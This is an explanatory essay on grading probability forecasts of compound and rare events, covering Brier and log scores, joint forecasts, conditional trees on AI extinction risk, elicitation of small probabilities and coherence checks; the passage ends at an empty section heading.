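# Scoring forecasts of compound and tail events

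## What a score on separate questions leaves out

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a given bank fails this year. Forecast evaluation grades these statements against what happens. Researchers mostly grade separate yes/no questions, with one probability per question, and rank human forecasters and AI systems by their average grades. But risk assessment often requires the chance that several things go wrong together, or the chance of a rare extreme. Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues point out in *A typology of compound weather and climate events* that combinations of drivers and hazards cause many climate-related disasters, and that the prediction of such combinations "is still in its infancy".

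### Grading a single probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 70% for rain gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) applied the original formula to ten rain forecasts. That formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double today's figure.

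Brier's worry was that forecasters would play the system, stating whatever would score well instead of what they thought. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating their actual belief, and the Brier score has this property. Suppose an event has probability *q* and the forecaster states *f*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

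The last term does not depend on *f*, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *q*, so any other forecast gives a worse expected score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches the same result by setting the derivative to zero. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while one who believes 70% and reports 100% has an expected score of 0.30. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, fails this test. It gives the same mark to 70% and 100%, and also to 40% and 0.1%, which is a serious defect if the event is a catastrophe.

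The other standard grade is the log score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, credit it to a 1952 paper by Good. The 70% forecaster gets −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. This rule is also proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, but a forecaster who gives 0.1% to an event that then happens gets a log score of 6.9, and one who gives it zero gets infinity.

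Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is different from either grade. About one in five of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 20% happen. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing almost nothing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a question about each one's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed one gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is less well calibrated, since one in five of the 10% events happened, but it is more useful. Both the Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099 per question) and the log score (0.032 against 0.056) correctly rank it as better.

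### Two forecasters with the same record

All of these grades apply to a marginal forecast, which is a probability for one event regardless of the others. A joint forecast gives a probability to every combination of outcomes, or cell, of several events, and these probabilities add up to 1. Two yes/no events, A and B, have four cells. The cell probabilities determine the conditional forecasts, such as the probability of B given A, and the probability of the compound event that both happen.

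Suppose A is the failure of a hospital's grid supply in a severe storm and B is the failure of its backup generator in the same storm, each with a probability of 0.10. Forecaster I thinks the two failures are independent. Forecaster D thinks that whatever causes one, such as floodwater, tends to cause the other.

| Cell | Forecaster I | Forecaster D |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.01 | 0.05 |
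| A only | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| B only | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Both forecasters give A a probability of 0.10 (the sum of the first two rows) and B a probability of 0.10 (the sum of the first and third). They therefore get identical Brier scores on the separate questions whatever happens: 0.81 for each event that occurs and 0.01 for each that does not. If a hundred such storms brought ten grid failures and ten generator failures, each forecaster would average 0.09 on each question, whether the failures coincided five times or never. Yet forecaster D's probability for the double failure is five times forecaster I's. If the grid fails, forecaster I gives the generator a 10% chance of failing, while forecaster D gives it 50%.

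Suppose losing either supply alone costs the hospital almost nothing, but losing both costs 100 million. A planner can buy protection for 2 million that removes the loss entirely. On I's forecast, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 million = 1 million, so the protection is not worth buying. On D's forecast, the expected loss is 5 million, so the protection is worth buying. If D is right and the planner follows I, the hospital bears an expected loss of 5 million that it could have avoided for 2 million. If I is right and the planner follows D, the hospital spends 2 million to avoid an expected loss of 1 million. Even years of separate scores on A and B would not help the planner choose between I and D.

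The chance of at least one failure is 0.19 under I and 0.15 under D. A planner who pays a fixed call-out fee once per storm if anything breaks should therefore budget more under I. Which forecast is more alarming depends on the loss, and the two marginals alone do not determine either probability.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a coin. One agent believes that every toss lands heads with probability 2/3, independently. The other believes that the coin has either two heads (probability 2/3) or two tails (1/3). Both give each single toss a 1/3 chance of tails, but for ten tails in a row the first agent's probability is 1/3 to the tenth power, about one in 59,000, and the second's is still 1/3. The second agent's tosses are linked because they all depend on the unknown type of coin, and many real risks are linked in the same way.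 Another example in the paper applies this to a decision. A service recommends two films out of four and wants the customer to like at least one. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing an unknown customer, and the other two only 50%, so ranking the films by their individual chances picks the first pair. But the 50% films appeal to opposite types of customer, so nearly every customer likes at least one of them, while more than one in ten like neither film in the first pair.

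Calibration tests can miss the problem just as scores do. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated a quantity at ten successive times and compared it with forecasts whose distribution at each time was exactly right but whose correlations between times faded too quickly or too slowly. Only tests that consider the ten values together can detect the error.

The evidence on how often forecasters with equal marginal records differ on joint forecasts is so far indirect. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) compared machine-learning systems after tuning and found that they performed about equally on marginal predictions but differed significantly on joint ones. Those systems were doing classification, which is very different from forecasting geopolitics or storms, but the result still makes it unsafe to assume that a good marginal record carries over to joint forecasts.

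### Why ordinary questions carry so little information here

One reason is that organisers rarely ask about rare or joint events. The best-known evidence of human forecasting skill comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the 2010s. These tournaments identified the "superforecasters", people with consistently excellent records. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the organisers deliberately chose questions that experts had placed between 10% and 90%, because questions outside that range separate forecasters poorly. This was sensible for the purpose, but A and B are at the edge of that range, and the probability that both happen is outside it on either forecaster's numbers. Compound events tend to fall outside the range. For example, three independent events at 10% each have a one in a thousand chance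 of all happening.

The tournaments therefore left skill at forecasting tail events, the rare outcomes at the extremes of a distribution, mostly unmeasured. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the gains from selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how fast. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) go further, arguing in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgment fails to reflect tail risk and that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods for assessing it. The two sides partly agree on scoring, since Tetlock and colleagues accept that tail risks need different metrics, with forecasts of whole distributions and rules such as the log score.

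Question sets for AI systems have a similar gap. AI systems have probably drawn level with superforecasters on ordinary questions in ForecastBench, a public benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In the benchmark's original design, described by Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *ForecastBench*, 500 of the 1,000 questions for AI systems were pairs, and a system had to give a probability for each combination of the two outcomes. This matters because some outcomes are related. In the paper's example, a record high for the S&P 500 has little to do with Spain winning the World Cup but a good deal to do with a recession. None of the 200 questions for humans was a pair, because expert forecasters are expensive, so the first round produced no human baseline for joint forecasts. Good Judgment also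 objects, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the benchmark has only yes/no questions, when most clients want a distribution. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters and has an interest in the matter, but the Institute evidently saw the gap too, since it scheduled questions about quantiles for autumn 2026.

Asking more questions about rare events is of limited help, because so few of them resolve yes. Of 100 independent questions about events with a true probability of 1%, one resolves yes on average, and in 37% of such sets none does. Pairs of events have the same problem. If I and D forecast twenty pairs like the one above, each independent of the others, and D is right, there is still a 36% chance that both events occur in none of the pairs.

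If none of the events in a question set occur, the best score goes to a forecaster who gave them all a probability of zero. Something similar happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions concerned low-probability events that did not occur. Such a result cannot show that a forecaster who said 3% was right and one who said zero was wrong.

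Simulation is one way around the shortage. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) replays a simulated city a thousand times from the same starting point, which is impossible in the real world, to get a good estimate of each event's true probability. It defines a tail question as one whose event occurs at least once but in at most 5% of the replays, and it obtained 940 of them from 15 cities.

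The last reason is squared error itself. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and a forecaster says 0.1%, ten times too low. By the formula above, this mistake raises the expected Brier score by (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081. Calling a fair coin 51% raises it by 0.0001, so the Brier score penalizes a tenfold error about a disaster less than a one-point error about a coin. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the tenfold error is about 0.014, some seventy times that for the coin error, which is why Lee and colleagues grade their tail questions with a logarithmic measure, in bits. No scoring rule makes up for missing data, however. It takes roughly 2,000 independent questions under the Brier score, and about 1,100 under the log score, for the correct 1% forecast to beat the 0.1% forecast by two standard errors.

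Averaging scores over a mix of questions can further hide skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues take 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the rest has an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events but moderate skill on the others averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, because lower scores are better.

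People also disagree about how to rank wrong forecasts. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson considers an event with a true probability of 1/10 and two wrong forecasts, 0 and 1/4. The Brier score ranks 0 higher. Jewson thinks this is backwards, because a forecast of 0 declares impossible something that happens one time in ten, and he wants meteorologists to drop the score. He admits that his case rests on intuition, not proof. The example doesn't show that the score is improper, since the best forecast is still 1/10, and anyone whose losses grow with the absolute error in the probability could defend the Brier ranking. But a planner facing a loss of 100 would find it hard to be comfortable with that ranking.

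The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked AI models to forecast quantities in a simulated strategy game that tend to grow fast and sometimes collapse. On yes/no questions with a single threshold, the more capable models did better (a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and performance). On a score that adds up the squared error over every possible threshold, they did worse (−0.42 at the longest horizon, with an uncertainty interval that only just excludes zero). The correlation also changed sign when the researchers computed both scores from the same forecasts, so the way they asked the questions does not explain the difference. The more capable models had extended the growth too far and set the upper end of their range much too high, which hardly affects the score on a yes/no question about a threshold near the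 middle.

The first steps in filling these gaps are to choose the events, get a probability for every cell, and check that the probabilities are consistent. The next step is to grade the forecasts, using the log score for the joint forecast as a whole, separate tests of dependence and of the tails, and backtests that treat a past period as one linked scenario and use only what people knew at the time. The remaining topics are forecasts with little data, which rest mostly on priors (probabilities held before any evidence specific to the question), and the comparison between people and AI systems.

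## Choosing the events and asking for their joint probabilities

### Working back from the loss

The hospital lost 100 million in one cell of the table and almost nothing in the others. Organisers of forecasting tournaments rarely start from such a table. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are a poor fit for people who need to act on forecasts of threats to humanity, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A planner can start from the losses, listing the outcomes that cause them and then writing questions that describe those outcomes.

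Suppose the hospital's batteries can run critical equipment for four hours. The loss then begins when both supplies have been down together for longer than that. The grid event should therefore be more than four hours without mains power during the period the protection would cover, say one storm season. "The grid fails" is too broad, because a ten-minute outage satisfies it.

The planner needs a rule for when the two failures count as happening together. If the grid goes down in August and the generator breaks in October, a season-long table counts this as "both", although no patient was in danger. To avoid this, the planner has to forecast storm by storm or define the overlap as a separate event. Nobody can tell whether the generator would have failed in a storm in which nobody started it, so the cell "B only" makes sense only if staff run the generator in every storm. If they don't, the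 planner can ask for the probability that the generator fails given that the grid does, but that forecast can't be scored in the nine storms in ten when the grid holds.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned experts' remarks about AI risk into questions with exact rules. For each draft question, they considered how much of the expert's meaning it kept, which cases would produce a false yes or a false no, how practical it would be to settle, and how much effort it required from forecasters. One of the resulting questions still combined two different outcomes. It resolves yes if by 2070 no AI system is both generally capable and aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people intend. A yes therefore covers both the case where all the capable systems are misaligned and the case where nobody has built a capable system. Assuming a yes, experts who worried about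 AI multiplied their estimate of extinction risk by 1.5 on average, while superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8, possibly because they took a yes to mean that no such system existed. Asking about "a generally capable system exists" and "it is aligned" as two events would have put these cases in separate cells.

The same writers moved thresholds or dropped conditions when a question's probability came out too extreme, because they wanted answers that would teach forecasters something. A planner worried about a tail event shouldn't do that. If the loss starts at four hours, the threshold should be four hours, even if the probability is half a percent.

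### Shortening the table

With *n* yes/no events there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of outcomes. Their probabilities sum to 1, so a forecaster has to supply 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. That is 3 numbers for two events, 7 for three, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten. At one minute per number, ten events would take about 17 hours. There are several ways to ask for fewer numbers.

| Method | Numbers for ten events | What the forecaster takes for granted |
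|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 1,023 | Nothing |
| Chain of conditional forecasts | 10, for the cell in which all ten happen | Nothing, but the other cells stay blank |
| Bayesian network with at most two direct influences per event | At most 35 | No links except those drawn |
| Individual probabilities and pairwise correlations | 55 | The pairs settle the larger combinations |
| Simulated futures | None directly | The simulator has the links right |

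Asking for every cell is the best choice for two or three events, and ForecastBench does this with its pairs. With more events, forecasters tire, and many cells are so small that people round them to zero.

A chain uses the identity P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Let C be the closure of the hospital's evacuation road, also with a probability of 0.10. If forecaster D thinks that the road closes in 60% of the storms that knock out both supplies, the chain gives 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03. Ignoring the conditions and multiplying 0.10 three times gives 0.001, which is thirty times lower. Errors also multiply, so a forecaster who understates each of five steps by a fifth gets about a third of the right answer. The chain also covers only one sequence of events, and another may cause the loss.

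In a Bayesian network, the forecaster draws arrows from causes to effects and gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose that a serious flood has a probability of 0.10, and that each power supply fails with probability 0.7 in a flood and 1/30 otherwise, independently of the other. Each supply then fails with probability 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, and both fail with probability 0.049 + 0.001 = 0.05, which are D's numbers from the previous section. The forecaster supplied five numbers, while a full table of three events needs seven. With ten supplies, the network would need 21 numbers and the full table 2,047. But if the forecaster leaves out the flood, the network gives I's answer of 0.01, and the forecaster can't tell from the network that a cause is missing.

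Pairwise correlations and individual probabilities don't fully determine the joint probabilities of three or more events. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.10, and each pair happens together with probability 0.05 (a correlation of about 0.44). The probability that all three happen together can then be anything from 0 to 0.05. To choose a value, the forecaster needs a further assumption, usually a copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how quantities move together. Some stated correlations are also impossible. An event at 10% and an event at 1% cannot have a correlation above about 0.30, because both can happen together at most 1% of the time.

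A forecaster can simulate a list of possible futures instead of stating probabilities directly. The probability of any combination of events is then the share of futures in which it occurs. This works easily for large numbers of events but poorly for rare ones, since an event with a probability of 0.1% occurs about once in a thousand runs, and often not at all. More runs solve that problem, but they don't correct a simulator in which a link between events is wrong or missing.

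*The shared world model behind every forecast*, by FutureSearch, dates attempts to record such links from 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a US research organisation, filled in "cross-impact matrices" by hand. These grids show how much each event would shift the probability of every other. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks followed in the 1980s. Both methods took more time than experts had. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, now has AI agents find the links between thousands of questions and adjust related forecasts to fit. It reports that this slightly improved the marginal forecasts of all nine agents it tried, lowering their Brier scores by 0.0003 to 0.0031.

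### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to find the events that would be most informative about a distant outcome. They used conditional trees, which are simplified Bayesian networks that end in one "ultimate question". Theirs was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees named events that would change their estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely at their point in the tree. The team turned these into 75 questions.

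Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, first spending about a minute on each. Thirteen questions went on to a longer survey that took about 20 minutes per question, and eleven concerned experts rated random subsets of the thirteen. The superforecasters initially put the extinction risk at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%.

The rating measures how far an answer would be expected to move the forecaster. Write U for extinction and *c* for the event in the question. The distance between an old probability *q* and a new one *p* is

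D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The informativeness of the question is the average of the two possible moves, weighted by their probabilities:

P(*c*) × D(P(U given *c*), P(U)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(U given not *c*), P(U)).

Dividing this by the maximum possible, which is the value for a question that settles U completely, gives a percentage.

One superforecaster gave a probability of only 0.5% that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting many people out of their money, voting, free movement, the internet, or some housing and jobs, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The formula gives 0.0020, or 25% of the maximum of 0.0079. An unlikely event can therefore be very informative if much of the risk comes from scenarios in which it happens. Here those scenarios made up half of the 0.1% risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%).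 The other seven thought the event much likelier, at 18% on average, but would hardly have changed their estimates if it happened.

This single answer also raised the question's average across the eight forecasters to 3.55%, the best score among questions resolving by 2030. Without that forecaster, it would have scored about 0.5%. The best question overall, at 6.34%, also ranked first because of one forecaster's strong opinion. It asked whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill over a million people and the world's response would fail to reduce the risk.

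For comparison, the researchers had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among those resolving from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

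The direction of the result is easy to believe because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, the platforms were not trying to find informative questions. Its size is much less certain. Removing the one extreme answer would cut the ninefold advantage to roughly sixfold, and no difference between two individual questions was significant. The groups also disagreed about which questions were informative. The experts' top question, about aligned systems by 2070, scored 14.7% of the maximum with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. Above all, the ratings measure only what forecasters expect to learn. Nobody can check whether their conditional forecasts are accurate until some of the events resolve, and many forecasters at first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their own estimate of the total risk.

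Seven of the superforecasters later gave a probability to each of the 16 combinations of four events, and an extinction risk for each combination. That makes 31 free numbers, exactly what a full joint table of five events requires. A spreadsheet showed them the total extinction risk that their answers implied. It averaged 0.94%, higher than in the earlier survey, mostly because two people had since raised their estimates. They estimated that the risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. In a simplified tree with two of the events, the superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that AI causes mass deaths *and* that experts come to consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap. They put the extinction risk in that case at 6.21%.

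The researchers averaged the probabilities of the combinations and the conditional risks separately, which can mislead when forecasters disagree widely. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5% and an extinction risk of 10% if it happens, and another gives it 50% and a risk of 0.1%. Both give the event and extinction together a probability of 0.05%. But the averages are 25.25% and 5.05%, which multiply to about 1.3%, about 25 times what either forecaster believes. When opinions are this divided, it is safer to average the joint probabilities cell by cell and then calculate the conditional ones.

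### Letting AI agents branch the future

The main drawback of conditional trees is the labour they require, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest language models as one way to reduce it. *WorldFork* (Wen and Gui, 2026) automates nearly the whole process. Its AI agents start from a public description of an event and write branching timelines. Each timeline has actors, constraints, possible endings and a share of the probability, called path mass. A reviewer can look up where a split came from and which claims support it.

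In principle, such a set gives a joint forecast with no extra work, because the probability of a combination is the total mass of the timelines in which it occurs. That probability is ambiguous when some timelines end without settling the question. If 5% of the mass ends with both supplies down and 10% is unresolved, the probability could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and rescaling the resolved part to 100% gives 5.6%. Wen and Gui record the unresolved mass and fix a rule for converting the timelines to one probability.

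The system was tested on 24 past events, with details masked so that the models would not simply remember the outcome. Compared with a version without branches, branching lowered the average Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214 and the log score from 0.725 to 0.581, and it did better on 17 of the 24 events. If the events were yes/no questions, a forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25 and 0.693, better than the version without branches, so part of the improvement came from comparing against a bad baseline. A plain average of the branching forecast and a direct answer from a model did slightly better than branching alone, with a Brier score of 0.205.

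Seventeen out of 24 is suggestive but not significant (p = 0.064). In a companion paper, *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui say they explored several comparisons and call the numbers descriptive. A bigger limitation for joint forecasting is that the scores grade only the final probability for each event, so it is still untested whether the timelines combine events in the right proportions.

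### Asking for small probabilities

Most cells of a joint forecast hold small probabilities, and people's answers in that range depend heavily on how they are asked. Alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%, close to the tournament experts' 6% and above the superforecasters' 1%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten reference odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then filled in the X in "1 in X" instead. The median for extinction was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median went from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

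The follow-up changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. In a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one commenter thought that odds alone would produce the shift, because people meet odds mainly in lotteries and percentages mainly in elections. Another suspected the list of remote examples, and the two discussed a sensible test that would give remote examples as percentages and everyday examples as odds. An Institute employee, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect on experts, who often had prior views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but it was a guess. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would shift an estimate by a factor of 750.

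A list of very rare events can lower a forecaster's answer, just as a scale from 0 to 100 can keep it high, so the lower number isn't necessarily closer to what the forecaster believes. An organiser can ask in both formats and report both answers. If they differ by a factor of a thousand, the forecaster probably has no stable belief about the event. Known risks are still useful for comparison if they lie on both sides of the plausible range. The organiser can also ask first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then for a number within it.

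Some forecasting platforms don't accept probabilities below 1%, or below 0.1%. This hardly matters for single questions about ordinary events, but it can make a joint forecast impossible to enter. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, and even at 0.1% each, their probabilities would add up to 102.4%. With fewer combinations, a 1% minimum still forces a forecaster to give a 1-in-1,000 combination ten times its probability.

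People also round without any platform forcing them to. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, used 764,448 forecasts from the IARPA tournaments to measure what rounding costs. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider band and compared the Brier scores. Two bands correspond to phrases such as "we judge", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to the vocabulary of US intelligence reports. Their later version, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions and gives these average increases in the Brier score:

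| Forecasters | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their scores were so low to start with, and a few questions inflate the averages. Their median losses were 10%, 55% and 142%. Rounding to the seven unequal bands that US intelligence adopted in 2015, which are narrower at the extremes, worsened superforecasters' scores by only 6.1% on average. Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts afterwards, so the study doesn't show how people would have forecast if they had answered in words.

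These figures probably understate the damage from rounding for tail events, because they are Brier scores. The log score penalizes rounding down to zero more than any other mistake, and 19% of the forecasts in the later data set were exactly 0% or 100%, while about three quarters were multiples of 5%. In the hospital example, seven equal bands would round both I's 1% and D's 5% to 7.1%. The planner would then buy the protection on either forecast, although it isn't worth the money at I's original 1%. Rounding errors also compound along a chain. Three steps of 14% give a joint probability of 0.27%, but rounding each step to 10% gives 0.1%.

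Asking a language model for several weighted estimates and averaging them might give finer numbers than asking for one. Jhang (2026) tested this in November 2026 in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. In one example, a model estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher is a long-haul truck driver and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, it answered 2%. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. About a quarter of that average comes from the highest estimate, which had a weight of only 0.10.

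That example is only an illustration, but Jhang also ran a controlled comparison. It used problems with known answers, such as the chance of a condition after a positive test, and asked for several estimates with or without weights. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. On a second set of problems, which described the same facts in different ways, it raised the error by 2.05 points and widened the gap between answers to the different descriptions by 3.88 points. When Jhang averaged the answers that came with weights, using the weights rather than ignoring them made a difference of only about 0.05 points, so the harm came from asking for them. An extra 2.75 points of error is serious when the cell's probability is only 1% or 5%. Having the model work briefly through the calculation brought the error close to the minimum, though that helps only where there is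 a calculation to do.

Jhang also asked, in a single answer, for the probabilities of three options that together covered every possibility, and rescaled them to sum to 100%. This improved one measure of error but did not produce a confirmed gain in accuracy.

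## Checking that the probabilities agree with one another

A forecaster who gives a grid failure a 10% chance can't also give a 12% chance to the grid and the generator both failing, because every double failure is a grid failure. Forecasts are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. An organiser can check coherence as soon as the forecasts arrive, without waiting for outcomes, so it is the first test available for events that may not happen for decades.

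### The rules

If A has probability *p* and B has probability *q*, then

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

The 12% exceeds the upper limit. The lower limit matters when both events are likely, because they then have to overlap. If two safeguards each have a 95% chance of working, the chance that both work is at least 90%.

The table gives the other common rules, with a forecast that breaks each. The examples for complements, nested events and rewording are real answers that Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, got from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking each question in a separate chat.

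| Rule | What must hold | A forecast that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 50% that a Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election, 55% that a non-Democrat does |
| Partition (exactly one outcome happens) | The probabilities sum to 1 | 45% that interest rates rise, 40% that they stay put, 25% that they fall |
| Nested events | The narrower event is no likelier than the wider one | 60% that Russia controls at least 70% of the Donbas on a given date, 80% that it controls at least 75% |
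| Rewording | The same event gets the same probability | 3% for at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, 10% for a death toll in four figures |
| Conditional forecasts | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 10% for a grid failure, 50% for a generator failure if the grid fails, 2% for both |
| Averaging over conditions | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | 10% for a generator failure overall, 50% if the grid fails, 10% if it holds |

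The last mistake is easy to make. Someone who thinks a grid failure raises the generator's chance of failing above its overall 10% must also think that chance is below 10% when the grid holds. With forecaster D's numbers, it is 0.05/0.90, or 5.6%.

The organiser has to test all the probabilities at once, because they can be inconsistent even when every pair is within the limits above. Suppose a forecaster gives three events 50% each and says that no two of them can happen together. Each pair is within the limits, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, but the chance that one of the three happens would be 150%.

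### Betting against the forecaster

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a certain profit by betting at those odds. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the size of the certain profit, which it calculates in four steps.

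1. List the events and the probability *pᵢ* that the forecaster gave to each.
2. List the cells that can actually occur. Write *Mᵢⱼ* = 1 if event *i* happens in cell *j*, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor who buys *bᵢ* tickets on event *i* makes *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*) in cell *j*. A negative *bᵢ* means selling tickets to the forecaster.
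4. Choose the bets that make the profit in the worst cell as large as possible, with the sizes of the bets adding up to at most 1.

In symbols, the measure is the maximum over *b* of minⱼ Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*), with Σᵢ|*bᵢ*| ≤ 1. Finding it is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The quantity is a guaranteed profit *t*, and each cell adds the constraint that the bets earn at least *t* there. Standard software solves such problems exactly, as long as there aren't too many cells.

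Andrews and Sarkar give an example in which a model forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can profit by buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of a ticket on the wide one. The bettor pays 0.7833/3 and receives 0.8167/3, and the payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps 0.0111 per unit staked.

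The largest certain profit from bets of total size 1 is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any one probability. If a coherent forecast with probabilities *rᵢ* were true, the bets would earn Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *pᵢ*) on average. The profit in the worst cell can't exceed this average, and because the bets have total size 1, the average can't exceed the largest gap between an *rᵢ* and its *pᵢ*. The certain profit is therefore no more than the largest gap to the nearest coherent forecast, and by the minimax theorem of game theory the two are equal. In the stock example, the nearest coherent forecast raises the narrow ranges to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowers the wide one to 0.8056, so each number moves by 0.0111. In the example of three events at 50%, the measure is 1/12, so at least one of the stated probabilities is off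 by 8.3 percentage points or more.

A distance in percentage points is a poor way to detect inconsistent forecasts of tail events, because their probabilities are only a few points from zero. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the profit a trader could make from the inconsistency in a market whose payments follow the log score, so errors near 0 and 1 count more. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 50% and its complement 60%, and another gives 89% and 1%. Both totals miss 100% by ten points, and the Andrews and Sarkar measure is 0.05 for both. The logarithmic measure is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Paleka and colleagues count values of 0.01 or more as violations.

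### How often people break the rules

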